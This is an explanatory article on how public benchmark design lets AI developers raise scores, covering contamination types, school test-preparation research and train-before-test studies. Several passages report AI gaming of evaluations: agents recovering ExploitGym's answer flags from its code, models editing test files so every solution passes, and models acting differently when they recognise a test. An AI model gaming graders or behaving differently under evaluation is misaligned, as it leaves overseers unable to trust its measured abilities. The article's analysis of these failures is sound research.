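# How public benchmark design lets AI developers raise scores without seeing the answers

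## What a public benchmark shows and what it hides

An AI benchmark is a standardised test made up of a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to a model, and a rule for scoring the model's responses. Researchers use the scores to compare models and follow progress over time, and companies use them to advertise. Most of a benchmark's design is public. Even when the organisers keep the answers secret, anyone can usually see what the tasks look like, download the software that runs them, read how it awards points, and look up which models lead the ranking.

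A developer can use each of these facts about the public design to raise a score without access to the answers. This is called benchmark-specific optimisation. Some of it is ordinary preparation, like a student practising the format of an exam. But it makes the score harder to interpret, because people who consult a score mostly want to know how well the model will do other work, and a gain that comes from knowing the test may not carry over.

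### The parts of a benchmark

An item is one question or task. The answer key holds the correct answers or, for tasks such as programming, the hidden checks that a solution must pass. The harness is the software that presents items to the model, gives it any tools and memory the test allows, sets its limits and collects its output. Many authors call this a "scaffold". The scoring rule is the formula that turns outputs into a score, and a leaderboard is a published ranking of models by score.

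Benchmark designers often divide the test items by who may see them. Anyone can read the public set, while the organisers withhold the private set for official scoring. The organisers don't publish the semi-private set either, but they use it to test models that run only on a company's own servers. They have to send the items to the company to do this, and the company could in principle record them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small puzzle games, with 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private.

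Many public benchmarks do not keep their answers secret. CodeSOTA's *Every lab quotes the same benchmarks. How many can you train on?* lists 47 benchmarks that leading developers cite and classifies 33 of them as fully open, including the answers. CodeSOTA sells private tests, so it has an interest in reporting a high number of open benchmarks. Publishing the answers also creates a risk of contamination, in which information related to the answers reaches the model by a route other than the ability being tested.

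### One word problem from prompt to rank

GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic, is a convenient example because all of it is public. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released about 8,500 human-written problems with full solutions, most for training and the rest for testing. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest for $2 each. The task is to calculate how much she earns a day.

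A harness rarely sends the model just the problem. Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, a documentation page for a harness that the UK government publishes, gives the full template. It puts an instruction to work step by step before the problem and states twice that the reply must end with a line reading "ANSWER:" and the number. By default, the harness also supplies ten solved examples. EvalScope, another public harness, instructs the model to put the final answer inside a typeset box instead. A developer can learn the exact wording, the number of examples and the required reply format from pages like these. It can be harder to find out which template and settings produced a particular published score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists four public harnesses that run the same 198-question science test, GPQA-Diamond, each with its own template.

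The model then writes its reply. A good reply subtracts the seven eggs, multiplies the remaining nine by $2 and arrives at 18. The written steps affect the score even though nobody grades them. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to give only the answer, its success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

Next, a short program has to find the answer in the reply. Oumi, a software library for training models, publishes one for GSM8K that has two modes. The strict mode accepts only a number that follows four hash marks, the convention in GSM8K's own solutions. The flexible mode takes the last number anywhere in the reply. A model that finishes with "She makes $18 a day" therefore scores a point in the flexible mode but not in the strict one. A reply that ends "$18." fails even in the flexible mode, because the program compares strings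 of characters and extracts "18." with the full stop, which does not match "18". A developer can learn these rules, which have nothing to do with arithmetic, by reading some twenty lines of code.

The grading code compares the extracted number with the answer key. For Janet's ducks the key is 18, which EvalScope's documentation prints along with the worked solution. The reasoning isn't graded, so a model that reaches 18 by a faulty argument gets full credit, a weakness that Cobbe and colleagues point out. If GSM8K had a private test set, the organisers would withhold its questions and key, but the template, reply format, extraction code and later grading steps would still be public.

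The harness repeats the procedure for every test item and reports the percentage correct. The test has 1,319 items, according to a WalkingLabs training tutorial, so one more correct answer adds just under 0.08 of a percentage point. On GPQA-Diamond, one more adds half a point. The score then goes on a leaderboard, where a developer can see every rival's result and the distance to the next rank. Outsiders usually cannot tell from the leaderboard how many versions or settings the developer tried first.

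### The benchmarks that most of the evidence comes from

Nathan Lambert argues in a lecture on evaluation that popular benchmarks tend to reflect what developers are training for at the time. He describes a shift from basic knowledge and chat style to mathematics and code, and then to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. The tests below are in roughly the same order.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 14,079 four-option test questions across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Random guessing scores 25%, and the paper estimates expert performance at about 90%. The prompt format is public, including the five fixed examples for each subject.

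GSM8K's problems take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Each answer is a number, so a program can check it.

SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model must edit a project's code to resolve each one (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The harness then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group fail until the problem is fixed, and those in the second check that nothing else has broken. However, the projects and their later fixes are on the open web. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores, citing faulty tests and signs that the solutions were in models' training data (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*).

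A test of this type has a far more elaborate public setup than a word problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the tools the research group gives the model for running commands and editing files, how much text the model may process before the harness cuts it off (2 million tokens, or word fragments, excluding reused text), and the 16 items the group leaves out because they do not run reliably. The harness also blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix.

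The three ARC-AGI tests are designed to measure how well a system solves unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but requires longer reasoning; people take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. To score each level, the testing software divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%, for that level.

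Chatbot Arena has no answer key. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. According to NeuronFeed, the site turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo system in chess, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. The project began at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. Visitors invent the prompts, so nobody can see them in advance, but developers can study which replies voters like.

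### Where the knowledge enters a model

Training a language model begins with pretraining. The developer adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next fragment of text well, using an enormous body of text that typically includes web pages, books and computer code. Most of the model's factual knowledge comes from this stage. The developer chooses the text and can include more material that resembles a test, such as multiple-choice questions or worked arithmetic.

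Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, usually prompts paired with good responses. GSM8K's training problems exist for this purpose, and using them breaks no rule. A model trained on them learns arithmetic, but it also learns how the test's problems are worded and how to lay out a solution. A result in the MMLU paper illustrates how much fine-tuning can matter. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was given only examples in the prompt and no such fine-tuning, scored 43.9%. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether UnifiedQA scored higher because of better knowledge or more familiarity with question-and-answer tests.

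In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When answers are easy to check, the same program can also grade the benchmark. verl's *Quickstart*, the introductory tutorial for a widely used training library, shows this setup for GSM8K. The model must put its final answer after four hash marks, and it receives a reward of 1 for a correct number in that form and 0 otherwise, so it learns the reply format along with the arithmetic. The tutorial's settings also measure performance on the public test set and save a copy of the model every ten steps. No test item enters the training data, but a developer who kept the copy with the best test score would be using the test to choose the model.

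Some knowledge of the design is useful only during testing, when the model's parameters are fixed. The developer, or whoever runs the test, still chooses the prompt, the tools, the amount of reasoning and the number of attempts. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem and had a second model, the verifier, pick the most promising. They likened the improvement to making the model about 30 times larger. This kind of gain comes from the whole setup, so a customer who asks the same model for a single answer does not get it.

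### Why designers publish their tests, and why scores are worth money

The most practical reason to make a benchmark public is to let researchers compare results. Two percentages are hard to compare if one team asked for a boxed answer and the other for a bare number, and other researchers cannot repeat a measurement without seeing its prompts. According to the documentation of *lm-eval 0.4.12*, a harness with more than 60 academic benchmarks, its prompts are public so that results can be reproduced and compared between papers.

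A public test also gives researchers in a field a common goal. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how benchmarks grew from a tool for funding decisions into the main way of coordinating research on shared problems. It borrows the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's phrase "iron rule" to describe how a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the best existing score.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt says he thinks public benchmarks should have failed. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test data locked away, but they put it on the internet, where model builders competed over the same items for years. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". His evidence that they worked is that model rankings stayed stable. Models that did better on ImageNet,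 the image-recognition test behind the advances of the 2010s, also did better on many other datasets. When researchers trained the leading designs from scratch on a deliberately different collection of images, the models ranked in the same order. Their accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

That record is less reassuring about language models. The retraining experiment gave every model design the same training data, but developers now assemble their own, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it resembles the test. Hardt compares this to an exam for which a worse student may have crammed harder, and he concludes that differences in preparation can change the models' rankings as well as their scores.

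Benchmark results have affected funding for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA made the field's best systems look poor and helped to reduce its funding drastically. ImageNet revived interest in 2012. Hardt notes that technology executives now quote MMLU scores to shareholders, and Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) describes SWE-bench as one of the benchmarks that AI companies love to list when they release a model.

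Arena has built a business on the demand for scores. Developers try out models there before release; OpenAI entered GPT-5 under the codename "summit", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The company also sells developers detailed analyses of their models' performance, based on its users' feedback. That service had brought it to $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion. The Chinese technology site IT之家, which reported the deal in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), added that developers had found during the year that their models could score highly by playing to a benchmark's rules without being correspondingly capable, and that business customers were no longer satisfied with standardised scores.

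## How optimising for a test differs from seeing its answers

Benchmark-specific optimisation means raising a score by doing something because of the test, without access to its answers. For example, a developer might choose different training data or reword the prompt to suit the test. A company whose GSM8K score rises because it built a better general model has not optimised for GSM8K, since it would have done the same work without the test.

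A test can influence a model's training indirectly. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data mixtures by comparing how alternatives affected benchmark results. Developers who do this are using the benchmark to choose what the model is trained on, even if nobody writes any test-like questions.

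The definition leaves open whether the gain carries over to other work, but some writers include in theirs that it does not. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the popular word "benchmaxxing" for optimising towards a benchmark without its test items, and identifies it by a high score that does not transfer to altered or newly written items. But practising a test's format can also teach a model something useful, so it is better to measure transfer than to assume there is none.

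### Four things that are easily confused with it

Contamination can produce the same rise in score, but it sometimes leaves more specific traces. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested base models, which have been through pretraining only. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their correct answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, together with the reference solutions, and in one problem it copied the misspelling "examble". Knowing HumanEval's format could make a model good at short programming problems, but it could not lead the model to reproduce that misspelling.

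A model can also find the answer during the test. A coding agent may come across the human fix in a project's history or find a page of solutions online. The developer may not know about this or want it to happen. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) discusses a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The answer to each task is a "flag", a string of text that is supposed to prove that the attack worked. Within hours the agents had worked out the scheme that generates the flags, which OpenAI says can be recovered from the benchmark's published code. The public design gave the answers away, so exploiting it falls outside the definition.

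Tampering with the grader differs from both optimising for a test and seeing its answers. Angulo and colleagues distinguish between actions that change what the model knows about the answer and actions that change what the grading software does with an answer already fixed. A model tampers with the grader if it edits a test file so that every solution passes. A developer who reads GSM8K's extraction code and trains a model to finish with a bare number is not tampering, because the software still works as intended.

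A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. For example, it might refuse a dangerous request that it would carry out for a customer. This is a change in conduct, whereas optimisation changes how well the model can do the task or how much of its ability shows up in the score. Training on a public test's format could produce both effects, because a familiar format may make the test easier to recognise.

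### Why a private test set closes only one route

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types, according to what reaches the model and which remedy fails to stop it. They use the term broadly, to include some benchmark-specific optimisation.

| Type | What reaches the model | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item itself, in any wording | Keeping items private; removing them from training data |
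| Derivative | The document behind the item | Tracking sources; writing items that require several sources |
| Temporal | The later event that settled the answer | Using questions still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern that the items share | Varying items while keeping the ability they require; generating fresh ones |
| Acquired | The answer, during the run | Cleaning and isolating the test environment; reviewing transcripts |

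Suppose a hospital uses published case reports to write a private test in which a model must identify the gene that causes a patient's disease. Nobody outside the hospital has seen the items, so direct contamination is impossible as long as they stay private. However, the case reports may have been in the model's pretraining data, and the model may simply reproduce the gene each one named.

The hospital could give the model only evidence that predates the gene's discovery and ask for a prediction. If the model's training ended after the discovery, it can recall the result without being given any of the original reports. Writing new items about unresolved cases would prevent this recall, but they may follow a template that appears thousands of times in the training data. If the hospital also varies the template, a model with web access may look the answer up during the test. Each remedy leaves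 the next route to a correct answer open, and secrecy closes only the first route.

That last claim is slightly too strong. Keeping a private test off the web also stops an agent from getting answers by finding the test there during the run. But it doesn't stop the agent from finding answers left in the test environment or source documents available online, so the broader argument holds.

Distributional leakage overlaps with legitimate preparation. The model has seen many problems built the same way as those in the test, but it has seen no test item or source document and doesn't know how any particular question turned out. The same is true of a pupil who has done a lot of arithmetic homework. Angulo and colleagues call it contamination when the pattern is so familiar that the model can bypass the reasoning the test was supposed to require. They set no universal threshold, because the answer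 depends on what the score is meant to measure. Familiarity with standard school word problems is part of the skill if the test is meant to measure how well a model solves such problems, but it is a shortcut if the test is meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar situations.

Contamination and benchmark-specific optimisation only partly overlap. Distributional contamination can occur without optimisation, when a pattern is common in web text but no developer aimed at the test. Much optimisation also falls outside the five types of contamination, because a better prompt, a harness with more useful tools or a reply format that suits the scoring rule gives the model no information about the answers. Angulo and colleagues therefore record prompting and effort separately from contamination in the disclosure form they propose. A carefully tuned harness could add several points to a score even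 when all five contamination checks find nothing.

### What school testing found

Educational researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised achievement tests, warned that continued use of a test would weaken the correlation between scores and the wider achievement they stand for, because teachers would come to treat the tested behaviour as the real objective. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes the warning and argues that later research confirmed it.

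Two better-known laws, Goodhart's and Campbell's, make related points. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in the context of monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the same decade that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paraphrase. Her version is stronger than the original, since a weakened correlation can still be informative.

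Goodhart's law implies that MMLU scores will become a poorer guide to general knowledge once developers train for MMLU. Campbell's law implies that research itself will shift towards whatever the test rewards. Neither law specifies how large these effects will be or explains how they arise.

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies seven forms of test preparation by their likely effect on what scores mean. Teachers can spend more time teaching, work harder or teach more effectively, all of which tend to produce real learning. At the other extreme, they can cheat. Reallocation, alignment and coaching fall in between.

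Reallocation within a subject means moving effort from material that the test leaves out to material that it emphasises. Coaching means preparing for narrow and often incidental details, such as the question format or how examiners award marks. One of Koretz's examples is a New York standard on comparing numbers in scientific notation. Four of the five items set over four years asked pupils to pick the largest of four such numbers. A teacher could tell the class to find the biggest exponent and, if there was a tie, the biggest number in front. Pupils could then answer correctly without knowing what an exponent is.

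Koretz explains the difference by treating a test as a bundle of elements. Each has a test weight, which is how strongly it affects the score, and an inference weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. As a simple sum, if performance on element *i* changes by Δp<sub>i</sub>, with test weight w<sub>i</sub> and inference weight v<sub>i</sub>, the score overstates the real gain by

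Σ (w<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>i</sub>) Δp<sub>i</sub>

Suppose a test covers five of a subject's ten equally important topics, and a school shifts its effort towards those five. If performance rises by 20 points on each tested topic and falls by 10 on each of the others, the score goes up by 20 points but mastery of the subject goes up by only 5. The other 15 points come from reallocation, even though every tested answer reflects real knowledge. Coaching mostly works on elements with an inference weight of zero, meaning that they affect the score but are irrelevant to mastery of the subject. For example, beginning a line with "ANSWER:" can greatly affect a model's score on some GSM8K harnesses, although it has nothing to do with arithmetic.

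*Exam results*, in its summary of Koretz's book *Measuring Up*, lists alignment, which means matching the curriculum to the test, as a separate response. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) argues that alignment is not enough to prevent score inflation, even when the test is a good one and covers the right material. In the clearest case, Kentucky introduced a test in the early 1990s with rewards and sanctions for schools, and the legislature required it to follow the frameworks of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test with low stakes. Two years later, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on the national one.

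Scores can be inflated this way only if something about the test's content, format, style or scoring is known beforehand, as Koretz explained in Education Week (2008). Teachers have to infer these things from past tests, but an AI developer can download them. But predictability also makes measurements consistent. In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, Neal (2013) observes that the design features that make a test reliable also make coaching worthwhile. He suggests separate tests for measuring pupils and for judging their teachers.

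The analogy with schools has limits. A pupil has a fixed number of hours, so time spent on exam technique is taken from other learning, while a developer can often add training data without removing any. Coaching a model may therefore give it a misleadingly high score without making it worse at anything, so educators' concern about lost learning may not apply.

### Changing a feature that should not matter

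For Koretz, the important question is whether predictability lets pupils improve more on the items they are given than they would on items drawn at random from everything the test could acceptably have included. This suggests testing an AI benchmark by changing a public feature that is irrelevant to the ability being measured, such as the reply format, the names in a word problem or the layout of a tool's output, and seeing whether the gain remains.

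The comparison needs four scores. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test before its developer optimises for it and 80% afterwards. On a version with different formatting, the earlier model scores 56% and the later one 61%. The gain is 20 points on the original and 5 on the altered version, so a quarter of the gain carries over. Testing only the later model would show a 19-point drop between the two versions, which overstates the problem because the earlier model also drops 4 points.

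Published comparisons often lack an earlier model known to be free of tuning for the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test in which researchers had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are large, but some of the difference may be because the changed tasks were harder, and there was no untuned model known to compare them with.

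Angulo and colleagues recommend a similar check for distributional contamination. They add that whoever reports the score should choose the changes before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer could try twenty changes and publish the five that the model handled well. They treat a larger drop in score than chance would explain as evidence of a problem, but not as proof.

The check detects coaching better than reallocation. Renaming Janet and her ducks will not reveal that a model has practised arithmetic and neglected geometry. Evaluators need a different test of the same broad ability to detect that, as in Kentucky. Failing the check does not identify the cause either, since a model that has memorised the answer to a problem will also go wrong when the numbers change. The check measures how much a gain depends on the particular test, but evaluators still need to know where the training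 data came from to explain the gain.

Both kinds of evidence are needed for the hard cases:

- **Training on an official training split.** Using GSM8K's training problems is optimisation with permission. If the gain survives a new reply format and differently worded problems, the model has probably learned arithmetic. If it disappears when the harness stops asking for four hash marks, the model has mostly learned to type hash marks.

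- **Training on paraphrased test items.** This is contamination. Angulo and colleagues ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure, and here it would have. They cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items brought a model with 13 billion parameters up to the level of GPT-4. A model trained on many paraphrases might well cope with one more, so rewording the items is the wrong change to make. Changing the numbers, and with them the answers, is a better check.

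- **Training on machine-made lookalikes.** The classification depends on what went into the generator. If a developer gave it only the public format and examples outside the scored set, the result is optimisation, and it may also be distributional contamination in the wide sense. If the generator worked from the scored items, the lookalikes may be paraphrases under another name. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened, and a feature change will show only how well the training generalised.

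- **Tuning a harness on public examples.** This is optimisation, and whether the gain survives depends on what the developer built. A tool for taking notes should still help when the colours and controls of a puzzle game change, whereas code written to read one particular grid layout probably won't. If the public examples also count towards the official score, the developer has been tuning on scored items, and the result is no longer a measurement on unseen tasks.

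### Whether the practice is wrong

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task, which means using knowledge about an evaluation task to choose or shape training data, "is not a malpractice". They distinguish it from training on test data, which they say everyone can agree is wrong. Users want a model that answers questions and solves problems, so developers have good reasons to bring training closer to those tasks. They also doubt that anyone could enforce a ban on the practice, because outsiders cannot reliably find out what data a model was trained on.

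The paper's main analogy is the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. The paper proposes giving all language models the same task-specific training before comparing them.

The analogy with Olympic runners who train at altitude works well for fairness but less well for what the results mean. An Olympic race is the thing the athletes want to win, and hardly anyone uses the result to predict how they will do at some other activity, whereas people use benchmark scores almost entirely to predict how a model will do at other tasks. Altitude training also became popular because runners thought it made them better in general, and it is unclear whether practising multiple-choice questions does the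 same for a model.

Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that benchmarks turn a limited technical performance into public evidence of qualities such as "reasoning" or "safety". Decision-makers use the results to choose models, journalists use them to describe progress, and the winning companies gain trust and downloads. In their view, this can harm people who rely on the scores even when nobody has bad intentions. They call the harm structural because it can come from many individually defensible choices.

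Their strongest examples of gaming, however, mostly concern practices other than making training data resemble a benchmark. They cite Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the results for Llama 4 were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, which is selective reporting. Another example concerns access to the test. They criticise OpenAI for funding FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, under an arrangement that stayed secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, with only a verbal promise not to train on the problems. They offer SWE-bench as an example of training data made to resemble a benchmark, but they report what people assume developers do and don't measure how much it misleads anyone.

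The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. In experiments on 56 models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this kind of training distorts comparisons, and they conclude that it makes little sense to take benchmark results at face value. Both sides therefore accept that an unadjusted score can mislead, but they differ over whether to blame the developer or repair the comparison.

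It seems reasonable to judge how a developer prepares a model for a test separately from what it claims about the score. A developer who trains on GSM8K's official problems and says so has deceived nobody, and may have made a better model. If the same developer advertises the score as a measure of general reasoning without mentioning the preparation, buyers can't adjust for it. Giving every model the same preparation would help, but this requires suitable training data, enough computing power and the ability to train each model. Customers comparing commercial services usually don't have that ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also acknowledge that equal preparation may not correct for a developer's proprietary data.

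## Training on the form of the task

A benchmark item tests what a model knows and how well it handles the test's conventions at the same time. Here is a general-knowledge question in the multiple-choice form that MMLU uses:

> Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?
> A. Oxygen
> B. Nitrogen
> C. Argon
> D. Carbon dioxide
> Answer:

The correct reply is "B". To give it, a model has to recall that the gas is nitrogen, match nitrogen to its letter, and reply with the letter instead of a sentence. The completion form, which researchers call a "cloze" test, leaves out the list:

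> Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?
> Answer:

The harness now measures how likely the model is to continue with each of the four answers, and takes the most likely one as its choice. The model never sees the list of options or their letters. This task is close to pretraining, in which a base model learned to predict the next words in many sentences about the atmosphere. Choosing a letter from a list is a more specialised skill, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that small models have a particularly strong bias towards "A". If the correct answers are spread evenly across the four letters, a model that always answers "A" scores 25%, regardless of what it knows about gases.

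Free-response tests also have conventions, such as the reply formats of GSM8K. Models taking MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, are expected to put the final answer inside a typeset box. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes losing points to wrongly formatted answers as a well-known issue. A model can also follow the worked examples in a prompt more reliably if it was trained on thousands of similar ones.

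### Fifty-six models and a dividing line

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much this kind of preparation matters in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. All but one date from 2022 to 2024, so the figures describe that generation.

The study divided the models into those from before November 2023 and those from after it, because developers' technical reports began to mention relevant practices around then. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included examples of instructions and responses in their pretraining data, and the developer of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its data to look more like question answering. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 did not change the findings.

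Newer models might score higher simply because their developers spent more computing power on them. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the following equation to the scores on each benchmark:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy.
- C is the amount of computation in pretraining, estimated as six operations for each parameter and each token of training text.
- c is a threshold on the same logarithmic scale. Below it, the first term is zero and an older model does no better than guessing.
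- α is the gain in accuracy for each unit of log C above the threshold.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU and practically zero on GSM8K.
- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- θ is therefore the average lead of a newer model over an older model with the same pretraining computation.

The estimate of θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that developers had become much better at using computation to improve models' knowledge and reasoning.

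The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. When they tested the models again, the difference between newer and older models was close to zero and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained far more than the newer ones, and some had risen from chance level by more than ten points. This is what one would expect if the newer models had already had plenty of similar training.

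A control experiment tested this explanation by creating the gap on purpose. Using only the older models, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger ones on the same practice data. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had beaten the older ones. The lead disappeared again when both groups were fine-tuned further. The fine-tuned older models also became hard to tell apart from newer ones. Given only a model's computation and its GSM8K score, a classifier could separate older from newer models 73.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the fine-tuned versions of the older models, its accuracy was 52.5%.

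### Changing the form of the question

The newer models might also have led on MMLU because its questions and answers had leaked into their training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge, which contains school-level questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Harnesses normally run both in completion form, and in that form the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the same items as lettered lists in the style of MMLU, the newer models led by roughly as much as they had on MMLU. This lead disappeared after the researchers trained all the models on multiple-choice questions from other tests.

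The researchers also ran the experiment in the opposite direction. When they put MMLU in completion form, the newer models' lead shrank until it was no longer significant. If the newer models had known more facts, or had memorised the correct answers, they should have kept much of their lead in both forms. The researchers conclude that the newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions.

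Practice on the form of a task can also raise scores on a restricted test. The organisers of a popular leaderboard chose GPQA, a graduate-level science test, partly because its restricted access made contamination unlikely. Newer models still led on it, but their lead shrank to 0.2 of a percentage point or less once all the models had the same practice. The same happened on MuSR, a recent reasoning test. On two harder benchmarks, more of the lead remained. Practice removed only 19% of it on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and 33% on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The practice questions mostly had four options, so the models had little training in choosing "E" or "F". When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead remaining after practice fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Poorly matched practice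 may therefore explain some of the remaining lead, though a real difference in ability could too.

Giving every model the same practice on the form of the task changed their ranking as well as their scores. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved 21. On MMLU, they moved an average of 4.8 places. Before the practice, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and Pythia models of every size seemed to be guessing. After it, all three families improved with computation at about the same rate.

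The practice also affected emergence, in which an ability seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. On MMLU, models without practice began to score above chance at about 10<sup>22</sup> pretraining operations. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>, a seventeenth as many. Smaller models evidently had some of the knowledge being tested but could not express it in the required form without practice.

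### Train before test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) call this equal preparation "train before test" in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They then checked whether the resulting 1,464 fine-tuned models ranked similarly across benchmarks.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The average rose from 0.52 without the training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even tests of the same subject had disagreed before the training,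 which raised τ for the two mathematics benchmarks from 0.55 to 0.84.

Fine-tuning could have made the rankings more consistent without making them more accurate, simply by imposing a common order. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models without using any tasks, by how well each predicted text that people wrote in 2025, after all the models had been released. For base models, this ranking before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (average τ of 0.78), so the order after fine-tuning mostly reflected something already present in the models. The agreement was weaker for models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions (τ of 0.51). The researchers had also excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the method may work less well elsewhere.

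Zhang and colleagues say the method measures a model's "potential", meaning what the model can achieve after adaptation, and recommend using the method alongside ordinary testing. But many benchmarks no longer come with the training data it needs.

### Practice without a training set

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tried to avoid using training data because they had found that the choice of data strongly affects scores. When they fine-tuned the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections, its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

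Their alternative uses reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model practises on one problem with a known answer and receives a reward when it answers correctly. This teaches it what a complete reply should look like. In the second, it practises on the benchmark's questions without the answer key. It writes 32 replies to each question. The most common final answer counts as correct, and replies that give it earn a reward.

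Wang and Heckel checked whether models trained on test questions without the answers were fitting those particular questions. They split MATH500 into two halves of 250 questions, trained on one half and tested on the other. The models scored almost equally well on both halves.

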